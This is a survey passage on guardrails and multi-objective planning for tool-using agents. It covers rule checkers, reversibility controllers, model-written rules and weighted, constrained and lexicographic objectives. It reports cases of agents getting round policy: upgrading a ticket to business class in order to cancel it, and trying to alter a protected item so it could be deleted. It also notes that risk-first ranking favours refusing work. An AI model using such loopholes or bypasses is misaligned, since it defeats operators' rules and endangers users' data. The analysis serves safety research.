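In the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the agent without a guardrail, because it writes a new plan after each customer message. For Opus in the airline tasks, planning took a median of 2.7 seconds per turn and acting took 1.6. The monitor adds almost no time. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan each, and Soteria was cheaper on them for all four models because the plan cut out wasted steps.

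### Loopholes in the rules

A proof covers only the rules as written. In one airline task, a customer asked an agent without a guardrail to cancel two reservations. The airline lets customers cancel business-class tickets, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues count this as a policy violation, but their formula for eligibility requires only that an earlier lookup shows a business-class ticket. If the agent had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and checked that no flight had been flown, the same workaround would apparently have satisfied all 24 airline rules.

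The database rules have a similar gap. A command to delete rows must contain the word "WHERE", which introduces the condition that selects them. This blocks a command with no condition, but a condition that is true of every row would pass the check and empty the table.

The proof also relies on the tool contracts. Soteria aborts the run if a tool's result contradicts its contract. But if the verification tool wrongly approves a corrupt backup, nothing contradicts the contract, and the agent may delete the only good copy.

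### Blocking what the agent can't undo

A general rule against irreversible actions could replace many specific rules. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that blocks a tool call unless it can find a way to undo it. The controller uses an ontology, a structured description of the tools and how they relate to one another. A person specifies which call reverses which, under what conditions, and what is lost in the reversal. The controller combines this information with the current state of the database and searches backwards for a sequence of calls that would restore that state.

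Each step of the undo sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal gets $w$, a weight of at most 1 that the person assigned to it. If the reversal works only under some condition, the score is $w$ when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Partial compensation gets $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ reflects losses such as a cancellation fee. Actions that use something up for good or affect the outside world get 0. The sequence's score is its lowest step score, and POLAR blocks the call if this is below 0.80.

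This design can handle the backup example well. The person could enter deletion as reversible if a copy exists, so the same call might get 0.99 with a backup and 0 without one.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on airline, retail and telecom tasks with six models, attempting 150 runs for each combination. The table gives average task reward, from 0 to 1, for four of the models.

| Model | Airline, no guardrail | Airline, POLAR | Retail, no guardrail | Retail, POLAR |
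|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

POLAR improved results in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, mostly those with weaker models. In the retail domain, it treated returns and exchanges as irreversible effects on the outside world and blocked them, although customers may legitimately ask for both. With GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked 150 attempted returns.

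Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an undo sequence. Kang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with a version of POLAR that recognised only exact reversals. The airline ontology contains none, so this version blocked nearly every call that would change the database. That raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may score better when it changes less, because many of its changes are wrong. The benchmark doesn't record harm, so the results don't show how much damage POLAR prevented.

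POLAR takes little compute to run because it makes no extra language-model calls. But it never tests the undo sequence it finds, and an operator has to write a new ontology for each set of tools.

### Rules that a language model writes

*TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, took its rules from existing safety regulations, though someone still had to assemble them in advance. At each step, a program selected the five most relevant regulations, and GPT-4 checked the proposed action against them. If the agent kept repeating a violation after feedback, the run stopped.

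In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes three to five rules for each new task. A rule for cleaning up a to-do list might be never to delete protected items. The model then proposes several actions, combines good ones and alters poor ones. GPT-4o picks the action that best balances safety and usefulness, and the run stops if every candidate breaks the rules.

Wan and colleagues tested LCO on ToolEmu, a set of 144 risky cases in which a language model simulates the tools. The model reads a tool's description and the agent's call, then makes up a plausible result. Researchers can therefore test dangerous actions without building the tools or putting anything real at risk. Privacy leaks make up 19% of the cases, financial losses 16%, and lost or corrupted data 6%. In one case, the user asks the agent to delete all to-do items with "Test" in the title. An agent without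 LCO found that one item was protected and tried to edit the item's status to bypass the protection.

The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, found unsafe behaviour. The middle column gives the rates for a prompt that tells the agent to put safety first.

| Model | No safeguard | Safety-first prompt | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% | 16.2% | 7.0% |
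| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.1% | 14.6% | 6.3% |

For GPT-3.5, the prompt was as safe as LCO and had a higher helpfulness score, 8.41 against 6.24. LCO was much safer than the prompt on the other models, though slightly less helpful for GPT-4. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second set of results in the same paper gives LCO's unsafe rate as 2.1% for GPT-3.5 and 0.7% for GPT-4.

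Proposing five candidates per step increased the agent's token use from 1,030 to 6,830 per task and its average delay from 2.6 to 12.5 seconds. Three candidates gave nearly the same safety with 4,890 tokens and a delay of 9.3 seconds.

Unlike Soteria and POLAR, LCO can produce a rule for a danger that no policy document mentions. But no person checks the rules before the agent acts, and GPT-4o can misjudge whether an action follows them. In a test against human answers, it chose the right action 92.5% of the time.

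### What rules leave undecided

Rules remove plans from the search but don't rank the ones that remain. The backup rule, for example, doesn't determine how many questions the agent should ask a person. Two plans that follow every rule can also differ in the harm they risk. The planner needs an objective to choose between them, with the rules as constraints.

Harms that nobody listed are a bigger gap. The backup rule covers deletion but not a bad merge or an edit that overwrites a record with blanks. The operator can add rules for these cases, and will probably do so after the first accident.

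Breaking a safety rule would sometimes be right. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to delete a record without a verified backup, which takes an hour, and a customer record with card numbers has appeared on a public web page. Deleting the record immediately is probably better than leaving the numbers exposed, but the rule blocks it. The operator could write an exception for leaks, but only after thinking of the case. In a new case, the agent would have to estimate risk by comparing the probable harm of deleting with that of waiting.

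Defenders of rules can reply that predictability is worth these losses. A company's lawyers can read 24 rules and approve them before the agent starts work. After an accident, an engineer can find the rule that permitted the call and correct it for every later run. Kang and colleagues make a similar case for POLAR, because each refusal can be traced to a particular entry in the ontology. A risk score from a language model is much harder to inspect, and it may change if someone rewords the request. An agent that can make its own exceptions may also make them when an attacker supplies a convincing story.

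This is a strong argument for a short list of serious, easily recognised actions, such as emptying a table or paying a new recipient. The operator can send the rare exception to a person, though this takes some time and attention. The argument is weaker where people can't agree on what to forbid. When Zhang and colleagues had people review automatically generated danger definitions for DESPITE, the reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks overall, but 55% of those based on social norms.

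## Combining success, cost and risk in one objective

After safety rules remove the forbidden plans, a planner still has to choose among the rest. Suppose an agent does the same kind of job thousands of times and has three plans for it. All three succeed equally often, but they differ in cost and in how often they cause an irreversible error, such as permanently losing a customer record.

| Plan | Cost per run | Chance of an irreversible error |
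|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 5% |
| B | $2.00 | 3% |
| C | $3.00 | 0.2% |

An agent might act at once, check one more source first, or check that source and also have a stronger model review the evidence. None of these plans is both cheaper and safer than another, so the choice depends on how the planner weighs success, cost and risk. It can add the terms together, set limits, put one goal strictly first, or show the options to a person, and these methods lead to different choices.

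### Adding the terms together

A weighted sum converts everything into one unit, here dollars:

$$J(\pi)=V\,S(\pi)-C(\pi)-H\,R(\pi)$$

$V$ is the value of a success, $H$ is the harm of one error, and $R(\pi)$ is the chance of an error. Since the three plans succeed equally often, $V$ does not affect their ranking, and the best plan has the lowest $C(\pi)+H\,R(\pi)$. An operator who worries about rare disasters can replace the expected harm, $H\,R(\pi)$, with a measure of tail risk.

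| Harm of one error | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.10 | $2.60 | $3.04 | A |
| $60 | $3.10 | $3.80 | $3.12 | A |
| $100 | $5.10 | $5.00 | $3.20 | C |
| $1,000 | $50.10 | $32.00 | $5.00 | C |

A is best when an error costs less than about $60.42, and C is best when it costs more. B is never best, because it beats A only if an error costs more than $95 and beats C only if an error costs less than about $36.

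This is a general limitation of weighted sums. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no set of fixed weights will select a plan on a concave part of the Pareto front. On a graph of cost against risk, a straight line from A to C passes through a risk of 1.9% at a cost of $2.00. B also costs $2.00 but has a risk of 3%, so it lies on the higher-risk side of the line and no fixed weights will select it.

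The line also shows the average results the agent can get by mixing A and C across runs. If it uses C on about two thirds of its runs and A on the rest, it spends $2.00 on average, the same as with B, but makes errors on only 1.9% of runs. B is therefore a poor plan for an operator who cares about averages over thousands of runs, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. B makes sense only if each run has to meet some standard on its own.

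### Setting limits

Constrained optimisation improves one quantity while keeping others within limits. If no run may cost more than $2.50, the planner can look for the safest plan that fits:

$$\min_{\pi} R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le \$2.50$$

C is too expensive and B is safer than A, so the planner chooses B.

For long tasks, researchers usually state the limits in a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action taken. The constrained version adds limits on running totals. Without the discount that many papers apply to later steps, the problem is

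$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i\;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a step, $c_i$ is the amount of resource or harm $i$ that the step adds, and $d_i$ is the limit on its total. Much of the theory comes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains the main results.

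The $\mathbb{E}$ in the formula means that the limits apply to averages. If cost only has to stay below $2.50 on average, the agent can choose C 83% of the time and A otherwise. Its error rate is then about 1.0%, a third of B's, but the 83% of runs that use C each cost more than $2.50.

An average limit also makes the right plan for one job depend on the other jobs. Suppose half of the company's jobs are harmless lookups that cost $1 each. The agent can then use C on all the others and still average $2.00. If the lookups stop, the agent has to go back to using A on some jobs, even though those jobs haven't changed.

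Choosing at random is often the best way to meet an average limit, and the blog post shows that plans without randomness can be much worse. It also points out that a random decision is hard to explain or defend, for example to a customer whose record was lost because a random number assigned the job to the cheap plan. But ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. Deciding whether any non-random rule meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

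### The price hidden in a limit

A limit doesn't mention the dollar value of an error, but it implies one. To find it, mathematicians fold the limit into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-2.50\big)$$

The number $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, measures how much the error rate falls for each extra dollar in the average budget. At the average limit of $2.50, $\lambda$ is 1.66 percentage points per dollar, so an extra 10 cents lowers the error rate by about 0.17 points. Its reciprocal is $60.42 per error, the value at which A and C tie in the weighted sum. $\lambda$ is the same for any average limit between $0.10 and $3.00, because the agent always meets the limit by mixing A and C.

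*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why a weighted sum with this price fixed can't replace the limit. At $60.42 per error, A and C have the same total, so a planner could use A every time and make errors on 5% of runs, or use C every time and exceed the limit. Even the correct price doesn't determine how often to use each one. One solution is to keep adjusting the price as the agent works, much as the Dual objective described earlier adjusts its penalty for overspending during training.

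### Putting one goal strictly first

Strict priority needs no price at all. It compares plans on the most important count and uses the next one only to break ties, in the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. The technical name is *lexicographic order*. With risk first, plan $\pi$ ranks above plan $\pi'$ when

$$R(\pi)<R(\pi')\quad\text{or}\quad\big(R(\pi)=R(\pi')\;\text{and}\;C(\pi)<C(\pi')\big)$$

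This rule selects C. With cost first, it selects A. Neither order can select B.

The problem with strict priority is that it allows any loss on the second criterion for the smallest gain on the first. Suppose a plan D costs $1,000 and has an error rate of 0.1%. An agent using the risk-first rule would choose D over C, paying $997 more on every run to prevent one error in a thousand runs. With a weighted sum, it would choose D only if an error cost more than $997,000. Two risk estimates are also almost never exactly equal, so a plan's cost would hardly ever affect the choice.

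A worse problem arises if the agent may refuse the job. Doing nothing has no cost and no risk of causing an error, so it ranks highest whether risk or cost comes first. To prevent this, success has to come first. But then a plan with a 90.1% chance of success and a 5% risk ranks above one with a 90.0% chance and a 0.2% risk.

An operator can soften the rule by treating every risk below some level as good enough. If that level is 4%, B and C both qualify, and B costs less. This replaces the strict priority with a rule that minimises cost subject to a limit on risk, and someone has to choose the limit.

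### Letting a person choose

The planner can also leave the trade-off to a person and only remove plans that nobody should want. What remains is the Pareto front:

$$\mathcal{P}=\big\{\pi:\text{no other plan is at least as good on } S,\,C \text{ and } R \text{ and better on one}\big\}$$

A, B and C are all on the front. A plan that cost $2.50 with a 4% risk would not be, because B is both cheaper and safer. If the person would accept random mixtures of A and C, B is not on the front either.

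Choosing from a table of three plans is easier than putting a dollar value on a lost record. Picking C over A implies that the operator values avoiding an error at more than $60. An operator who picks B can't be using fixed weights and probably has a limit in mind for each run.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a procedure in which the system works out the best plan for each way of valuing the goals, and someone selects one. The agent carries it out, and an overseer reviews the result and adjusts the choice. They argue that the engineers who build a system are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for how it is used, so the people who are responsible need to see what they give up by choosing one plan over another.

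For an agent that makes many small decisions, the main drawback is that choosing takes a person's attention. At $30 an hour, a person who spends one minute on the table uses 50 cents' worth of time, five times the cost of plan A. It makes more sense to ask the person once for each kind of job and turn the answer into a weight or a limit. With three criteria and many possible plans, the front may also be too long to read. The planner then has to show a selection, and how it selects can influence the person's choice.

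### Whether one number can be enough

A weighted sum gives every plan a single score. Researchers disagree about whether any single score can capture what people want from an agent.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising a reward, one number that the agent receives at each step, is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Their example is a squirrel that only minimises hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. They also write that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

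Their hypothesis is about which abilities will emerge. The claim that any goal can be written as a reward is a separate one, the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, who is also one of the paper's authors. This is the claim that matters for a planner. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what it requires. They start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which is the foundation of expected-utility theory. It shows that a person's preferences among uncertain options can be expressed as the average of a single number, called utility, if and only if they meet four conditions:

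1. *Completeness*: the person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a mixture of X and Z is better than the same mixture of Y and Z.
4. *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

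The theorem allows utility functions other than weighted sums. For example, an operator with a limit of $2.50 per run can subtract a penalty from the utility of any run that exceeds it. If an error costs $100 and the penalty is $5, the totals are $5.10 for A, $5.00 for B and $8.20 for C, so B has the lowest total. Vamplew and colleagues' point about concave regions of the Pareto front is therefore a good objection to fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out combining the objectives into a single number.

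A limit on average cost, however, conflicts with independence. An operator with such a limit prefers A to C, since using C every time breaks the limit. Independence then implies that A is also better than any mixture of A and C. But under the average limit, the mixture with 83% C is the best option, so no utility function can produce this ranking. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result, that rewards that stay the same over time can't capture a class of goals that includes constrained Markov decision processes.

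Giving risk strict priority conflicts with continuity. Finishing the job for free is better than finishing it for $1, which is better than an irreversible error. Continuity implies that some chance of the error, perhaps one in a billion, is small enough to accept to save the dollar. A risk-first rule rules out every such chance. Vamplew and colleagues correctly cite strict priority as a preference that no single number can represent. But people who say safety comes first still risk a crash by driving to a cheaper shop, so probably few of them have this preference.

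Completeness is harder to defend. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. An operator may have no view on how many leaked medical records are as bad as one wrongful payment. A defender of single numbers can rightly reply that the agent has to do something, and that whatever it does will imply an answer, but the agent would then be choosing that answer for the operator.

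Even if preferences meet all four conditions, a reward for each step may not be able to express them, because the utility may depend on the whole history of a run. Bowling and colleagues show this and add a fifth condition that allows each step's reward to be set without considering earlier steps. Roughly, the condition is that an extra step at the beginning may change how much the rest matters but can't reverse a preference about the rest.

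The backup in the duplicate-records example violates this condition. Stopping is better than deleting a doubtful record if there is no backup, but deleting may be better once there is one. If the agent sees only the command to delete, no fixed reward for that command is right in both cases. A designer can fix this by including whether a backup exists in what the agent observes at each step, so that deletions with and without a backup count as different steps. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that adding up rewards works only if preferences satisfy an extra condition.

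Vamplew and colleagues also raise practical objections that would apply even if the right number existed. If the price of an error rises from $50 to $500, an agent that has learned the cost and risk of its plans separately can switch from A to C immediately, while an agent that has learned only their total may have to learn again. Separate estimates also make it possible to explain a decision afterwards and to notice when a trade-off is unfamiliar. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Such a system should hand the decision to a person if it can, or shut down safely.

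Silver and colleagues regard problems with several objectives as special cases, and expect a general method for maximising one reward to solve them too. Vamplew and colleagues reply that problems with one reward are the special case, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They accept that an agent with one reward could learn to balance several goals by itself, as animals did through evolution, but think it is more practical to build that ability in.

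The practical objections are fairly easy to meet for an agent that uses tools. The planner can keep its estimates of success, cost and risk separate until it chooses a plan, though it still ranks the plans by a single number. The operator can then change the penalty for an error without retraining anything, and can use a log to see why the agent preferred one plan to another.

### Where the weights come from

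The most direct way to find $H$ is to estimate the cost of repairing the damage. If a lost record takes two hours to rebuild at $30 an hour, an error costs $60. A and C almost tie at that value, so a few minutes' difference in repair time could change which is better. But the wrong choice would cost very little, because A is only 2 cents cheaper than C at $60 per error. A large mistake in estimating $H$ matters much more. If the real harm is $600 because the customer leaves, A costs $30.10 per run in total and C costs $4.20.

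Many systems use weights that express importance instead of a price. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of agents, scores an action on several dimensions of risk and combines the scores into one figure. It weights them by "the relative importance" of each dimension or context. People can naturally be asked about importance, but their answers are incomplete without amounts. "Privacy matters twice as much as money" can't guide a tradeoff until somebody specifies how large a leak and how many dollars.

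For the same reason, a change of units can change the choice. Suppose the planner minimises cost plus 100 times the chance of an error. With cost in dollars, A scores 5.10 and C scores 3.20, so the planner chooses C. If a programmer switches the costs to cents but leaves the weight at 100, A scores 15 and C scores 300.2, so the planner chooses A. An error now counts as $1 of harm instead of $100, so the programmer should have multiplied the weight by 100 as well.

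If a planner rescales cost and risk before adding them, the amount it will spend to reduce risk depends on which other plans are on the list, even when the weights are fixed. Suppose it gives the cheapest plan a 0 for cost and the most expensive a 1, does the same for risk, and adds the two with weights of 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for risk. A scores 0.40, C scores 0.60 and B scores 0.63, so A wins with the lowest total. Suppose a plan that costs $30 and has a 5% risk is then added. Nobody would choose it, because it is no safer than A and 300 times as expensive. But it stretches the cost scale so much that C's cost score falls from 1 to about 0.1. C's total drops to 0.06, and C wins.

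Scales that are fixed in advance don't have this weakness. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which is about training search agents, adds a bonus for finding useful documents to the score for the answer. Both lie between 0 and 1 by definition, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, however well the wrong one was researched. The bonus can still reverse the order of answers whose scores are closer. An answer that scores 0.7 with no bonus ranks below one that scores 0.5 with the full bonus, because their totals are 0.70 and 0.75.

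The researchers also tested their choice of weight before training. They applied several weights to 3,840 saved runs and counted how often each weight reversed the order of two runs whose answers had different scores. An operator could do the same with an agent's old plans. If the agent would have chosen the same plans with an error priced at $30 and at $300, the exact price matters little, but for A and C the choice would change.

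### How agent designs use the rules

The objective in Xu and colleagues' survey of tool use, described earlier, is a weighted sum that counts risk as part of cost. Its weight $\lambda$ can't change the choice among A, B and C, because all three have the same expected reward and $\lambda$ multiplies dollars and errors alike. An operator who raises $\lambda$ to save money also makes the agent more cautious about harm, and it may refuse more jobs.

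Qi and colleagues favour explicit limits on tool calls, cost and exposure during planning, and describe constrained Markov decision processes as a way to formalise safety. They say that training under constraints makes violations less frequent, but that checks are still needed while the agent is running to catch the rest.

A more detailed design that uses constraints is R2A2, the Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture, which Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*. A language model suggests actions, and a world model predicts the reward and the harm that would follow from each. A filter blocks unsafe actions before they run, and a separate part of the agent reviews its past behaviour for mistakes. There can be several limits, for example on privacy leaks, irreversible actions and the use of resources. With a single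 limit on harm, the agent chooses its action and then updates the price of harm as follows:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;Q_R(s_t,a)+\lambda_t\big(d-Q_C(s_t,a)\big)$$

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,\big(Q_C(s_t,a_t)-d\big)\big\}$$

$Q_R$ is the expected future reward, $Q_C$ is the expected future harm, $d$ is the limit on harm, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda_t$ changes. Since $\lambda_t d$ is the same for every action, the first line is a weighted sum with $\lambda_t$ in place of $H$. The second line raises $\lambda_t$ when the chosen action's expected harm is above $d$ and lowers it when the expected harm is below $d$.

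This method can be applied to the three plans by treating each run as one action, limiting the chance of an error to 1%, and counting money spent as negative reward. If the price starts at $0 and $\eta$ is 100, the agent first chooses A, and the price rises by $4 after each run. After 16 runs, the price has passed $60.42, and C becomes the better choice. The agent then repeats a cycle of five runs with C and one with A. This is the same 83% mixture as before, and its error rate of 1.0% equals the limit.

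But the agent finds the right price by breaking the limit 16 times in a row, and the chance of at least one irreversible error in those runs is 56%. A starting price of $100 would prevent this, because the agent would use C for the first 50 runs while the price came down. However, the operator needs a rough idea of what an error costs to choose that starting price, and the method was supposed to find that cost. The filter could also prevent the problem by blocking every plan with a risk above 1%, but the agent would then use C every time and the adjustable price would have no effect.

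Su and colleagues state that under standard conditions the method settles on a plan that meets the limits to within a small margin. This helps with small harms that recur over many runs, such as refunds paid by mistake, but not with a harm that must never happen. The formula also compares future harm with the whole limit at every step. It doesn't subtract the harm that the run has already done, whereas TAS does so with its harm points. Su and colleagues present R2A2 as a blueprint and report no experiment with it.

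## Systems that optimise success, cost and risk together

Four papers from September and October 2026 report experiments with systems that optimise for several goals at once. SURE-Act, the controller that Liu, Jiao and colleagues trained for *Agents' Last Doubt*, is the closest of these to a joint planner because its score has separate terms for success, cost and risk.

### How SURE-Act scores an action

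SURE-Act is a small language model that steers an unmodified agent. At each turn it picks one of four kinds of action: ask the user, search for information without changing anything, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. The agent then writes the question or tool call itself, and for a tool call it has access only to tools of the chosen kind. SURE-Act picks the kind of action $a$ with the highest

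$$Q(x,a)=p_{\text{success}}-\lambda\,c-\eta\,p_{\text{critical}}$$

Here $x$ is the current situation and $p_{\text{success}}$ is the chance that the task succeeds if the agent takes this kind of action now and then carries on as usual. The expected interaction cost $c$ comes from a fixed charge for each type of interaction. The last term, $p_{\text{critical}}$, is the chance that the environment accepts an irreversible action without the required authorisation. In the main experiments, the weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ were both 1.

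Suppose an agent has found two customer records with the same phone number. With some invented estimates, the scores might be as follows.

| Next action | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of critical error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Search for more details | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Delete one record now | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

SURE-Act would search. If $\eta$ were below about 0.54, it would delete.

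With $\eta$ at 1, an unauthorised irreversible action counts as much as the failure of one task, whether it destroys one record or a thousand. The risk term also depends on whether the user authorised the action rather than on whether it did damage. If the user has authorised the agent to delete duplicates and it deletes a son's record by mistake, $p_{\text{critical}}$ doesn't change. The mistake lowers the score only if the environment counts the task as a failure.

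### Learning from copied environments

A log of an agent's past runs shows what happened after the actions the agent took, but not what would have happened after the alternatives. To find out, Liu, Jiao and colleagues used ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which an agent talks with a user over several turns and its tool calls change a simulated environment. They saved the environment at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each kind of action possible there. In each copy, the agent had to take that kind of action for one turn and then finished the task as it chose. This produced 3,115 outcomes, about three per decision point.

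SURE-Act learns from these outcomes with two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. The outcome loss is the squared error in its predictions of success, cost and critical errors. The ranking loss compares two actions at the same decision point. If action $a$ scored higher than action $b$ by $g_{ab}$, and $\hat{Q}$ stands for the predicted scores, the loss is

$$\ell_{ab}=\max\big\{0,\;g_{ab}-(\hat{Q}_a-\hat{Q}_b)\big\}$$

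The ranking loss reaches zero only when the predicted gap is at least as large as the real one. This loss is useful because accurate predictions can still put actions in the wrong order. In the example above, predicting 0.38 for searching and 0.39 for asking is off by only 0.05 each time but leads to the wrong choice. If both predictions were 0.2 too high, the order would stay the same and the choice would be correct.

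Liu, Jiao and colleagues tested the trained controllers on recorded decision points from task groups held out of training. Adding the ranking loss raised the average score of the chosen actions by 0.0309 compared with training on the outcome loss alone.

SURE-Act beat the best fixed choice, such as always searching, by 0.0092. A controller that always chose the best recorded action would beat it by 0.1107, so SURE-Act achieved about 8% of the possible gain. On 89 new task families, each a group of variants of one task, SURE-Act did no better than the best fixed choice.

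### How one trial can mislead the ranking

The researchers recorded a single run for each action, so the ranking loss may learn from good luck. Suppose a riskier action scores 0.1 higher than a safer one in 90% of trials and 2 lower in the other 10%. On average it is worse:

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 2=-0.11$$

With weights of 1, a run that fails and includes an unauthorised irreversible action scores 2 less than a successful run with the same interaction cost.

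Let $d$ be the predicted advantage of the riskier action. Averaged over many single trials, the ranking loss is

$$R(d)=0.9\max(0,\;0.1-d)+0.1\max(0,\;2+d)$$

As $d$ rises from −2 to 0.1, the first term falls nine times as fast as the second rises. Above 0.1, only the second term remains, so the loss increases. The minimum loss is therefore 0.21, at $d=0.1$, compared with 0.378 at the true average of −0.11. Training on the ranking loss alone would thus make the controller favour the riskier action. This happens whenever one action wins more often but loses by much more, which is typical of rare accidents.

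Liu, Jiao and colleagues prove this weakness themselves with an example in which the loss fails to account for a rare large gain. Their outcome loss counteracts this, because squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average. The two losses have equal weight in training, so their combined effect depends on the case.

Repeating each trial would help. With single trials, the riskier action comes out ahead 90% of the time. With an average of 20 trials, it would come out ahead only if none of them went wrong, which happens 12% of the time, but this would take 20 times as many runs.

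Chance clearly affected the data. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even though the agents ran at temperature zero. At that setting, a language model picks its most likely next word, so runs should be nearly repeatable.

How a run ends can also spoil the data. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Liu, Jiao and colleagues stopped the copied runs after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark scored every unfinished run zero. Handing the customer to a human was the only action that ended a run properly, so the controllers learned to choose it in every one of the 6,771 decisions. The researchers rightly treat this as a fault in their labels and draw no conclusion from it about SURE-Act.

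### What SURE-Act gained

The recorded outcomes show what happens when the controller steps in once and the agent then works alone, but in use the controller can step in at every turn. When SURE-Act could step in without restriction, it made 93% of the decisions, and the agent's score on ToolSandbox fell by 0.0707. That score measures how many of a task's milestones the agent reached, but is zero if the agent made a critical error.

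Liu, Jiao and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule. If SURE-Act proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it stops before the third is taken, and the agent makes the remaining decisions in the run. With this rule, SURE-Act made about 23% of the decisions and the score rose.

| Agent and tasks | Average gain | 95% interval across task families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, development families | 0.0344 | −0.0189 to 0.0804 |
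| Qwen3-4B, new families | 0.0575 | −0.0063 to 0.1303 |
| Qwen3-8B, new families | 0.0216 | −0.0211 to 0.0661 |
| Qwen3-14B, new families | 0.0252 | not reported |

The intervals come from resampling whole families of tasks, so they reflect how much the result depends on which families were in the test. All three include zero, so SURE-Act may not help on other kinds of task. The paper also gives much smaller error margins, of about 0.01, but these only measure how the result varies when the same families are divided up differently.

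SURE-Act did much better than two rules adapted from other systems. It scored 0.1506 higher than a rule from SAGE-Agent, which decides when to ask a clarifying question, and 0.1438 higher than one from Ding and colleagues' Calibrate-Then-Act. The intervals for both differences exclude zero. However, both rules overrode the agent at every decision, mostly to ask questions, and most of the difference probably arose because the rules made the agent worse. Neither comparison tests the complete system that the rule came from.

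A more informative baseline is a fixed schedule that stepped in about as often as SURE-Act, but always with the same kind of action. SURE-Act scored 0.0197 higher than this schedule in one experiment and 0.0136 higher in a repeat, but both intervals include zero. Its learned predictions may therefore improve little on a simple policy of stepping in a few times and then leaving the agent alone. Stepping back sooner also seems to help. On the new families, the gain was 0.0355 when SURE-Act stepped back after two identical proposals, 0.0225 after three, and −0.0072 after five.

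SURE-Act chose to ask the user a question at only 0.36% of decisions. One test used 24 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair lacked the same fact, but the agent could look it up in one, while only the user knew it in the other. SURE-Act preferred looking it up in both, so it got none of the 24 pairs right.

The risk term didn't make the agent safer either. The rate of critical errors rose in every evaluation for which it is reported, by between 0.0037 and 0.0220. On the development families, the milestone score rose by 0.0564 and the rate of critical errors by 0.0220. On those figures, and leaving interaction cost aside, an operator who considers a critical error more than about 2.6 times as bad as a failed task would be better off without SURE-Act. Liu, Jiao and colleagues say that their result is about competence, not safety.

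One likely reason is that SURE-Act learned little from the data about which actions are dangerous. Critical errors followed each of the four kinds of action, including asking a question, in between 3.4% and 4.8% of the recorded runs. Many of these errors must have come from something the agent did later in the run. The differences are so small that the risk term, at a weight of 1, can rarely change the choice of action. Halving or doubling that weight made no measurable difference.

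### Searching for a better program

A developer can also build the trade-off into the program around the model before it does any work. This program, called a harness, writes the prompts, decides how many times to call the model and extracts the answer from its output. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, let a coding agent, Claude Code, rewrite the harness again and again. Claude Code reads the earlier versions with their scores and logs, then writes a new version with one change. The new version replaces the current best if it has a higher

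$$R(h)=\text{accuracy}(h)+\text{safety}(h)-\lambda_t\,\text{tokens}(h)$$

The search tries about 100 versions for each type of task. The trade-off between tokens and accuracy is unclear, because the paper equates 1,000 tokens with one percentage point of accuracy in one place and with ten points in another.

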